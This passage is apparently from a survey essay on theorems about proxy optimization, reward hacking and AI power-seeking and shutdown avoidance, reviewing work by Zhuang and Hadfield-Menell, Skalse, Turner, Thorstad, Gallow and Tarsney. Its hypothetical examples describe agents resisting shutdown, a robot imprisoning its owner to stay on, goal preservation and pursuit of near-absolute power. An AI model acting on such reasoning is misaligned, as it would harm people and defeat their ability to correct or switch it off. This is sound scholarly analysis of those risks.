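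The first reviewer also suspected that the general results were distorted versions of a simpler case with linear utility, and asked for that case instead. The logarithmic example supports this suspicion. It doesn't fit the theorem as written, because the theorem requires functions defined for all numbers and zero has no logarithm. It does fit if each attribute is measured by its logarithm, x = ln(a) and y = ln(b). Utility is then x + y, and the constraint is that eˣ + eʸ can be at most 10. This moves the curve from the utility function into the constraint, and the catastrophe is the same. The utility function and the constraint therefore have to be judged together, by comparing how much of one thing the owner would give up for another with how much the constraint requires them to give up.

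The size of the loss also depends on the owner's attitude to risk. An owner with utility ln(a) + ln(b) and an owner with utility a × b rank all divisions of the 10 units in the same order, but only the first can suffer an unlimited loss. This is because they judge gambles differently. Suppose each can have either (6, 4) for certain or a gamble with a 99% chance of (5, 5) and a 1% chance that almost everything goes to a. The second owner takes the gamble even if the 1% outcome leaves no b. The first refuses if that outcome leaves less than about 0.04 units of b, and however small its probability, would still refuse if it left little enough b. Anyone who applies the unlimited version of the theorem to human values has to believe that people have the first owner's attitude to risk about something the proxy omits.

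The constraint also assumes that reducing an unmentioned attribute always allows the proxy to increase. Suppose a is ad revenue and b is users' well-being, and miserable users leave, so a can never exceed 4 times b. Revenue is then highest at (8, 2), so a robot that maximizes only revenue will leave b at 2. With logarithmic utility, the total falls from 3.22 to 2.77 and no further. The theorem doesn't cover this case because a fall in b from 2 to 1 would reduce the highest possible a. A robot will look after people to the extent that it depends on them, and the theorem describes what happens once that dependence ends.

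The charge is partly right, because the constraint guarantees that unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum, and the unlimited loss comes from a utility function with no lower bound. But the theorem shows exactly which assumptions produce the catastrophe, so a critic can dispute them one at a time.

The fourth reviewer rejected the whole set-up because it assumes an AI that can perform arbitrary tasks, whereas engineers build and test systems for specific ones. This objection is much weaker now that companies sell general-purpose systems. The reviewer also doubted that a single number can capture human preferences over such broad tasks, which remains a reasonable doubt about every theorem of this kind.

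### Neth's weaker conditions

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Sven Neth thinks the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee that anyone ends up worse off than when they started. In one of Neth's examples, the condition holds and utility is the sum of two attributes. The world starts at (2, 2) and the robot takes it to about (4.25, 0). Utility rises from 4 to about 4.25 because the second attribute reaches its lower bound before any serious harm occurs.

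*Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to the version Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell submitted for review, gives compactness as the key criterion. The later text gives two key criteria, the second of which is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. They seem to have noticed how much this second criterion matters only while revising.

The condition is too strong because it rules out every utility function with a worst possible value. Proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth therefore proposes two replacements:

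- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

The first theorem shows that a robot settling at its best state has driven all the unmentioned attributes to their minimum. Minimal Balance then implies that the owner could have done better, and Actual Balance implies that the owner would have been better off without the robot. Both conditions depend only on how the owner ranks states, so the choice between ln(a) + ln(b) and a × b no longer matters.

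If utility is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, the robot leaves the owner with a utility of 3.16. That is worse than the 4.47 of an owner who started at (5, 5), but better than the 2 of an owner who started at (1, 1) with 8 units idle. An owner who starts with equal amounts is worse off only if each is above 2.5. An incomplete proxy is therefore most dangerous to people who already have a fair amount of what it leaves out.

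Actual Balance is only one step from the conclusion, but people can still discuss it in concrete cases. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. Most academics could say, without knowing any mathematics, whether any number of papers could make up for all of them being insignificant.

### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and prove that each works in their model, under the extra assumptions that utility is concave, the constraint is convex and both are smooth. In the first, the robot must leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. If the proxy is the owner's true utility with those attributes held fixed, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Under this remedy, an owner with logarithmic utility who starts at (2, 4) ends at (6, 4), and utility rises from 2.08 to 3.18. An owner who starts at (5,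 5) gains nothing, because there are no spare resources.

The third reviewer pointed out that keeping things constant can itself be harmful. If a tree is growing and the proxy doesn't mention its height, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back. The remedy therefore suits a world that only the robot changes. It also requires the robot to keep constant a long list of attributes that, by assumption, nobody has told it about.

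In the second remedy, the owner checks the world at regular intervals and can change the proxy or switch the robot off. This doesn't help against a robot that might do anything that raises the proxy. Such a robot could destroy an enormous amount of b for a tiny gain in a before the first check, so the safest policy is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces unmentioned attributes only as far as the proxy benefits. If the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivity, an efficient robot makes the owner better off as long as it stays close to where it started. For instance, at (9, 1) the sensitivities are 0.11 for a and 1 for b, so the owner should tell the robot to increase b. The owner must then update the proxy before the robot moves too far.

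Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. At each check, the proxy includes the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot holds the rest fixed. Suppose three attributes share 10 units, utility is the sum of their logarithms, and the world starts at (7, 2, 1). If the robot finishes each task before the next check, it first evens out the first and third attributes, giving (4, 2, 4). It then evens out the first and second, giving (3, 3, 4), and then the first and third again, giving (3.5, 3, 3.5). As this continues, the world approaches an even split and utility rises from 2.64 towards 3.61.

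But the owner has to know which attributes are the most sensitive. The third reviewer objected that this requires knowing the true utility function, which the owner could then simply give to the robot. Neth makes the same objection and adds that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they value. Together these objections make the remedies hard to use, though they don't refute the proofs. The third reviewer also saw no proof of the submitted paper's claim that interaction with the human is *necessary*. The later abstract calls it "desirable".

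### Proxies that mention everything

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a very long list of attributes doesn't solve the problem. In its scenario, researchers test an agent's values before deployment and release the agent if those values are close enough to human ones. The paper calls the agent's values catastrophic if pursuing them with ever greater power reduces expected human value to its lowest level, whatever the starting point and the agent's method.

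One of their three models has two attributes or more, all of which the agent values. It may still exchange them at the wrong rate. Cross and colleagues prove that some proxy of this kind takes utility down to a given level if and only if the efficient frontier contains a state that bad. (The frontier consists of the states in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another.)

In the example with 10 units and square roots, every division that uses all 10 is on the frontier, and the worst is all a or all b. A proxy of 2a + b includes both attributes, but the robot still puts everything into a because each unit counts double there. The owner loses 29%, the same as if the proxy had omitted b. With 2√a + √b, which has the same wrong weights but includes diminishing returns, the robot stops at (8, 2) and the owner loses only 5%. In this example, including diminishing returns matters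 far more than getting the weights right.

The loss in this model is usually partial. Human value reaches its lowest feasible level only if some state is neither better nor worse than any other in every respect. Cross and colleagues consider such cases possible but not very natural.

In their other two models, error is how often the agent's values disagree with human ones. Suppose an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states. People value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 is wrong about only a quarter of the states, and it will cause the crash. If people regard no state as perfect, then in a finite world some catastrophic proxy can pass any test that tolerates even one wrong state. In a continuous world, one can pass any test that tolerates any error. Cross and colleagues construct it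 by copying the human values almost exactly and adding a very thin spike at the worst state.

These results prove that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that the results do not show how likely training is to produce one. They describe their own spike as unnatural. One could try to estimate the probability by assuming that training favours simple functions, but the estimate would depend on the programming language used to define simplicity, and a suitable choice of language could make it almost anything. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem has the same limitation.

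### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues look for proxies that are safe however hard an agent optimizes them. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward function. Otherwise, an agent can never lower the true reward by improving its proxy score.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is really worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for a clean attic than for a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards every room equally is not hackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and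 2, but it is if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two together.

Hardly any proxy remains safe if the robot can also act at random. The proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom gives a value of 1 to cleaning just the attic, and 0.9 to cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with a probability of 90%. It ranks the first policy higher, although their true values are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any random policy in an MDP, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward function does, or if one of the two functions is constant. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

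This theorem needs no resource constraint or diminishing returns, so it applies far more widely than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, but its conclusion is far weaker. For example, a robot that optimizes the hackable proxy for the attic and the bedroom cleans two rooms out of three, which is not a disaster. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative.

A later definition compares the optimized policy with a starting point, much as Actual Balance does. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues consider a proxy that correlates with the true reward under an ordinary reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition, under which hacking occurs if the policy that is best for the proxy has a lower true value than the reference policy. Suppose the reference robot cleans each room with 50%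 probability, which is worth 1.5 on average, and an optimizing robot ignores any room that earns it nothing. The proxy that rewards only the attic has a correlation of 0.58 with the true reward, but optimizing it yields a true reward of only 1, so this counts as hacking. Optimizing the proxy that rewards two rooms doesn't count, because it yields 2, which is more than the reference robot's 1.5.

### Errors with heavy tails

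Other theorems treat the gap between a proxy and the true goal as a random error. Each option's score is its true value plus the error, and an optimizer picks the highest-scoring option from a larger and larger set. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how common extremely large errors are.

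Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an error, and the two independently follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option that scores 10 then has a true value of 5 on average, and higher scores indicate higher true values on average. Now suppose the errors instead have a heavy tail, with one in ten above 10, one in a hundred above 100, and so on. Among a million options, the highest-scoring one will usually be the one with the largest error, which probably exceeds the next largest by hundreds of thousands. A difference of 2 or 3 in true value almost never affects which option scores highest, so that option's true value is about 0 on average, no better than a random pick.

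El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing too hard is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. The heavy tail in my example produces only the weak form, which wastes effort but leaves the result no worse than a random choice. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues also studied heavy-tailed errors in systems that learn from human ratings, and looked for conditions under which "catastrophic Goodhart", as they call it, is likely.

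Both analyses assumed that the error is independent of the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption. If the true value and the error jointly follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law can remain benign even when they are correlated. But if the true value follows an exponential distribution and the error has a heavy tail that depends on the true value, the expected true value falls to 0, the worst possible value, as the score rises.

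In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these theorems to call for a principled limit on how far companies optimize general-purpose AI. Developers can't specify exactly what they want, and training never satisfies even the specified objective exactly, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and training stops early. Maier and colleagues argue that the resulting error is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome, so the strong form is plausibly the default. Their case that some error is inevitable is convincing, but their claim about the default needs evidence about the errors themselves, because not knowing how heavy a tail is gives no reason to assume that it is heavy.

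### Bounded rewards and the information in a proxy

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) avoids the objection about unlimited losses by keeping all true rewards between −1 and 1. It compares an agent that knows nothing with one that knows the world but has the wrong goal. A robot with a random, untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function will rearrange the world to increase that reward, and almost any such rearrangement would be terrible for people. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the performance levels of these two agents.

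They then ask how much information about human preferences a proxy must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold t. Let v be the average true reward from maximizing the best possible reward function chosen without any such information, plus half the standard deviation. Let p be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. Then:

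bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [t · log₂(t/v) + (1 − t) · log₂((1 − t)/(1 − v))]

The part in brackets grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible and must provide alternatives for the many that won't be.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. The formula can also give much smaller numbers. With t = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p at one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which a company could easily supply. To make the part in brackets as large as a terabyte, v would need nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point. The conclusion that a safe proxy is impractical therefore depends on p or v being extraordinarily small, and Marklund and colleagues don't estimate either for a real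 system.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can learn that one blackout is bad without learning anything about another a second later. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this generalization helps little if all the outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work, although a designer would hope to teach the agent people's ability to extend their values to new cases.

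### Stopping in time

Most of these results concern an agent that optimizes without limit, so an obvious response is to optimize less. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can work if a penalty keeps the agent close to a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world. Even a tiny amount of information about human preferences is then enough for some proxy and some penalty strength to beat that policy. They call this Goldilocks' law, and it requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Cross and colleagues likewise recommend designs that don't always choose the best option, such as quantilizers.

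In 2023, Karwowski and colleagues proposed early stopping for reinforcement learning. Neth discusses a similar strategy for policy and AI, which he calls "chill optimization", in which people pursue the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, and look for a better one. This requires much less knowledge than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, since the owner needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. But harm may appear late or have causes other than the optimization, and the strategy works only if people can switch the system off.

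The proxy alone does not reveal when utility starts to fall. In the recommendation example, utility climbs from 16 to 20 as the proxy rises from 2 to 10, then falls to 14.1 as the proxy rises to 14.1. Someone who watches only revenue and engagement quality sees steady improvement throughout, so the designers need an independent way to notice when losses in diversity and well-being begin to outweigh further gains in the other two.

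## Whether the power-seeking theorems assume what they are cited to prove

Critics of the power-seeking theorems mostly accept the mathematics. They dispute the steps that lead from a robot avoiding its off switch to humanity losing control of its future. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis already contains one such step, because he infers what agents will pursue from what would be useful to them. Thorstad separates these two claims and adds a stronger one, which an argument for catastrophe needs:

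- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as money or survival, would help an agent achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

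Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes the first two claims in much the same way. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Some people suggested to him that a superintelligence could acquire wealth and technology so easily that it would pursue them anyway. He answered that how much an agent sacrifices depends on what it wants, so nobody can know that the sacrifice is small without knowing the agent's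 desires. This answer goes too far. Time spent earning money is time lost to an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible, and to agents with many other long-term goals. If they can earn money faster, they will more often find it worthwhile.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out a further difficulty for agents with several goals. Staying on may serve one goal without serving the agent's goals as a whole. For example, a robot might clean more floors by staying on but also want to obey an owner who tells it to switch off.

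In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin questions an even earlier step in the argument. He argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts based on probability or on fit don't support a dangerous form of convergence. This dispute doesn't arise in the theorems, where an agent's performance is measured by expected reward or utility.

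### Which step each theorem supports

The theorems support different parts of the chain, and each needs a further assumption before it bears on real agents.

| Result | What it supports | What its user has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues on POWER | Goal Realization, for keeping options open | Agents will pay whatever the options cost |
| Turner and colleagues on optimal actions | Goal Pursuit, for avoiding final states such as shutdown | An agent's goal is about as likely as its shuffled versions |
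| Turner and Tadepalli | The same, for many agents that choose imperfectly | The same |
| Krakovna and Kramar | Goal Pursuit, for avoiding shutdown in a new situation | Training doesn't strongly favour some of the goals that fit it |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, for taking resources | The agent cares little about people, and taking everything pays |

Only Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem can establish the last claim, and it does so by fixing the agent's values. Their agent takes resources from a region whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds D, the most its score for the region can vary. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes two ways an agent's values could be bad enough for a catastrophe. It might care far too little about disempowering people, which corresponds to a small D, or it might value some other goal so highly that achievable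 gains exceed even a large D. Thorstad objects that such a result concerns how an agent trades one value against another and has little to do with instrumental convergence. That seems right, because the result depends on how much the agent values the region compared with what it could gain elsewhere.

### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

Turner and colleagues wrote that agents that maximize average reward would generally stop their designers from deactivating them if they physically could. Thorstad calls the use of this result in arguments for catastrophe "premise shifting". A tendency to avoid shutdown helps people who warn of an AI takeover answer the objection that humans could switch the system off, but it doesn't explain why the system would try to take over.

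This objection is a little too quick, since a system could come into conflict with people simply because they tried to switch it off. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if agents regarded disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. Whether they would depends on their alternatives and the drawbacks of each. Suppose staying on is worth 100 points to a household robot and being switched off is worth nothing. If the robot asks its owner to leave it on, the owner agrees 95% of the time. If it locks the owner in the cellar, it stays on 99% of the time. A robot that cares only about staying on will lock the owner up, because that gives it an expected 99 points rather than 95, but a robot that would lose more than 4 points by imprisoning its owner will ask instead. Both robots are trying to avoid shutdown, so a theorem about shutdown doesn't distinguish between them.

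Thorstad also considers whether the theorems could support Turner and colleagues' conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. An agent might take resources to keep its options open, or to stop people from closing them off. But Gallow points out that getting rid of people could also remove options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. The theorems' use of the term POWER doesn't support the conjecture either, because a robot gains POWER by getting into a better position to achieve its goals, which might be to save the whales or drink green tea.

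The criticism applies to anyone who cites the theorems as proof that AI systems will seek power over people, but it does not contradict the theorems.

### Replacing the off switch with ten harmless rooms

In his most striking objection, Thorstad uses the theorems to reach a reassuring conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options available elsewhere, and most reward functions favour entering it.

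Suppose a robot that maximizes average reward can end up in any of three ordinary rooms or ten harmless ones. If all 13 rewards differ, a harmless room has the highest reward in 10/13, or 77%, of the possible ways to assign the rewards to rooms. The figure would be 25% if a single off state replaced the harmless rooms, and 99.7% if there were a thousand harmless rooms.

Turner's reply to the objection about splitting the off state into a million copies doesn't work here, because Dreamland's extra states would really exist in the robot's environment.

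Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger they identified is easy to fix, since designers could build a Dreamland and tell their agents about it. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between the sheep-counting states and value them similarly, they give up the counting method that made shutdown look unlikely. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply.

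The result depends heavily on which differences an agent cares about. If the robot gives all ten harmless rooms the same reward, they count as one possibility and are best in only a quarter of the reward assignments. If it also gives the three ordinary rooms the same reward as each other, the harmless rooms are best in half. A defender could reasonably say that an agent that is switched on can bring about many more kinds of outcome than one that is switched off, and that goals are likely to concern some of those differences. This is plausible for many useful goals, but it is a claim about goals that the theorem does not assume.

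Dreamland undermines the common reading of "most reward functions" as "most agents we are likely to build". It doesn't refute the theorem, since Thorstad applies it correctly.

### Goals that nobody shuffled

Thorstad's objection to shuffling is more general. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. The figures are the same for a robot choosing among three rooms and an off switch, but nobody would conclude that Thorstad has a 75% chance of being a criminal. Adding more possible crimes would raise the proportion without making him any more dangerous.

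Thorstad calls the shuffled values "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Counting the rearrangements could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with one of them. He argues that a capable learner, trained in a reasonably well-chosen environment, would not easily have ended up with one. Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include training, so it can't be used to test this claim.

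But the example doesn't show that AI systems resemble Thorstad. Human decency has causes, including evolution and upbringing, and an AI system would need something with the same effect. Thorstad offers some evidence of a resemblance in his criticism of informal arguments. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. His 2024 paper, however, distinguishes understanding that an act is wrong from being motivated to avoid it, and a good answer is stronger evidence of understanding than of motivation.

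That earlier paper also objects that many theorems assume too little about designers and consider agents without much moral understanding or motivation. Both objections concern how likely different goals are. An orbit can easily contain the reward function of a kind and conscientious agent, but the theorem counts that function once, like the others, however hard its designers worked to produce it.

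Another of the 2024 objections seems weaker. Thorstad thinks the models describe a "wise fool", clever enough to overcome human opposition but simple enough to represent with basic reinforcement learning. Psychologists consider such learning an adequate model of much animal thinking but of only part of human thinking. But an optimal policy is the best way of acting, however an agent works it out, so the theorem covers even a subtle planner with a rich understanding of the world if it maximizes reward. The objection does have force against the further assumption that such a planner's goals would fit into a reward function.

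It would be unfair to call the theorems themselves circular. Turner and colleagues' premises don't mention survival, resources or hostility to people, and it takes a nontrivial proof to derive a tendency to avoid shutdown from the structure of an environment. The argument becomes circular when somebody turns the theorems' count of goals into a probability by assuming that a goal and its rearrangements are about equally likely. That assumption would be false if designers could reliably produce the goals they wanted, so anyone who makes it has already assumed much of the difficulty of alignment that the argument is supposed to establish.

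### Gallow's random desires

Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects, and asks what would follow if a superintelligence's desires were random. His agent, Sia, is perfectly rational. Gallow gives each way the world might turn out a random number for how well it would satisfy her desires. He draws each number independently, with the same average and an equal chance of falling a given amount above or below it. The outcomes include what Sia did as well as what she got, so she may care about the means for their own sake.

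He proves that in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, so no act can have more than a 50% chance of being her favourite. With n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being her favourite, which is 25% for three acts.

Some acts are still likelier than others if every number comes from the same normal distribution. Sia then has a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average of several random numbers, and averages tend to be less extreme than single numbers. If σ is the standard deviation of a single number and an act leads to its possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

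standard deviation of the act's expected utility = σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

When an agent's desires are drawn at random, the standard deviation of an option's expected utility is σ for a certain outcome and about 0.71σ for a coin toss between two outcomes. Suppose Sia, such an agent, chooses between one certain outcome and two coin tosses, with no outcomes in common. The certain outcome is her favourite option about 37% of the time, and each coin toss about 32%. Gallow sees no clear reason to expect this bias towards options that leave less to chance to endanger humanity. A plan to exterminate people could leave a great deal to chance, because its result might depend on how they responded.

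Two more biases appear when Sia makes several decisions in a row. One is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. She waits on the first day unless the first prize is her favourite, so she has a 90% chance of waiting. Turner and colleagues' method gives the same figure for an agent with nine alternatives to being shut down.

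The other bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that make her choose a. If she keeps her desires, she gets the better of two random outcomes. If she changes them, she gets a third random outcome. When the values of all three outcomes have the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two-thirds of the time, though she might happen to like being changed.

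Gallow finds no general bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list: survival, resources, technology and cognitive enhancement. His example for survival is a game of Russian roulette. Sia can stop at once and stay alive, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death and, if she survives, face the same choice. Playing leaves her more choices later, so she may well play. If the game has at most two rounds and her desires follow the same normal distribution as before, playing at least once is the better plan about 64% of the time.

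Gallow's result about one-off decisions, though, has little bearing on resources, which are useful mainly for what an agent can do with them later. Sia is also an odd agent. Because Gallow draws a separate number for every complete outcome, she cares as much about how she gets something as about what she gets. Suppose one road leads to a choice of three prizes and another leads only to the first of them. If she cares only about prizes, the road with the choice is never worse. If she also has random preferences about the roads, the other road is better a quarter of the time. Engineers will probably build agents that care more about what they get than how they get it, and Gallow's model understates how strongly those agents would favour acquiring resources. Even in his own results, Sia tends to favour acquiring resources when they give her more choices later.

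This criticism doesn't affect Gallow's point about the size of the biases. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to choose either. Similarly, a random agent could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do either. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe, and that answering the question requires empirical work on what AI systems will want.

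*The Veto Variable* answers Gallow without relying on random goals. If a robot needs ten minutes to fetch some milk, switching it off after five makes it less likely to succeed. The same is true of any goal that takes time, so we can see why the robot might avoid shutdown without counting goals. This argument is convincing but narrow. Gallow uses a similar errand to show that an agent trying to deliver milk as soon as possible would only lose time by hoarding resources or improving its own mind.

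### The timing argument

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that even this item is mistaken. They distinguish means-rationality, which requires an agent to take suitable means to its ends, from ends-rationality, which requires it to have good reasons for the ends themselves. Bostrom's thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent does not violate means-rationality by abandoning its goal, because it never fails to take a required means to a goal it still has.

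A critic simplified one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and stops painting on the second day. By the authors' reasoning she is never irrational, because she works towards her goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second.

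The critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows she must keep that goal to get one. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that an agent may rationally set itself up to fail at a goal it won't have when the failure occurs. The critic countered that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent still has the goal at that later time.

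In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, some readers put the dispute in terms of utility functions. Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips a day for ten days. If after the first day it changes its goal to baking cakes, it will make 10 paperclips instead of 100. An agent that judges all ten days by its present goal therefore keeps that goal. An agent that looks only one day ahead has no preference, since it makes 10 paperclips on the first day either way. An agent that judges each day by the goal it will have that day has a reason to adopt a goal that is extremely easy to satisfy.

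Southan, who took part in the discussion, denied that the argument depends on short-sightedness. He said that keeping a goal is usually rational, and that the paper claims only that abandoning one is not instrumentally irrational. It does not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. He also found it plausible that AI systems would have preferences that lead them to preserve their goals, but considered this a different argument that relies on more assumptions than Bostrom's.

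The critics have the better case about the agents in the power-seeking theorems, since those agents judge the whole future by one fixed reward function. In any case, the timing argument doesn't affect the theorems, because they don't include a choice about whether to change that function. If the argument succeeds, it refutes the broader claim that rationality alone makes every agent protect its goals. An agent that didn't mind losing its goal would be easier to correct, but one critic noted that attempts to describe such an agent formally have so far been unsatisfactory.

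### Tarsney's defence and the case of near-absolute power

Tarsney tries to prove a more general result than the existing theorems. He represents an agent's situation as a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. The agent maximizes the expected value of a random utility function. Tarsney assumes that each assignment of utilities is as likely as its rearrangements, that no range of assignments has zero probability, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

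Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries over the outcomes. In the simplest case, one situation offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, so a random agent is more likely to choose the first. Tarsney suggests that survival often fits this case, because a living agent could usually get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing.

A stronger result applies when a situation expands the agent's abilities in every direction. Suppose there are three outcomes, and a weak agent can give any one of them a probability of 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. For a stronger agent, the figures are 80% and 10%. If the outcomes have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the weak agent can get an expected utility of 0.625 and the strong one 0.85. The strong position is better for every agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes, so a random agent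 is practically certain to choose it. Extra money or computing power might have this effect, though Tarsney says that the comparison requires a good deal of idealization.

Real choices are rarely so clear, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney therefore also compares situations after relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. This gives a weaker result, and an extra option may then make no difference to which choice a random agent is likely to make. In his example, going up gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Once A and B are swapped, going down offers everything that going up does, plus one more lottery. But an agent goes up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A, so a random agent is equally likely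 to do either.

He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make any one of them three times as likely as each of the rest. An easily pleased agent, which gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and the last a utility of 0, has an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 0.92 from the second. A demanding agent, which gives only one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, expects 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. Predicting which option a random agent will probably choose therefore requires knowing which kind of goal is more common.

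This difficulty largely disappears for an agent that could bring about any outcome. Such absolute power is the best position an agent that maximizes expected utility could have, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that most of these agents would find such power tempting unless their prospects were already very good or seeking power was very costly. The ten outcomes illustrate both exceptions. Suppose an agent can already make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, and can risk that position to try for absolute power. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. The demanding agent will take the gamble if its chance of success is above 25%, but the easily pleased agent needs more than 92%.

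This is the best reply to Gallow and Thorstad, because it identifies circumstances in which weak assumptions about goals do support a prediction about extreme behaviour. It still doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because power in Tarsney's sense need not come at anyone else's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but Tarsney leaves for future work the question of when an agent would disempower others.

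He also leaves open whether real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Some might dislike seeking power, though he suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to think this more likely than the opposite. If future AI systems have many rivals, in a world where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous, he expects instrumental convergence to be relatively little help in predicting what they will do.

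### The theorems as evidence of a default pressure

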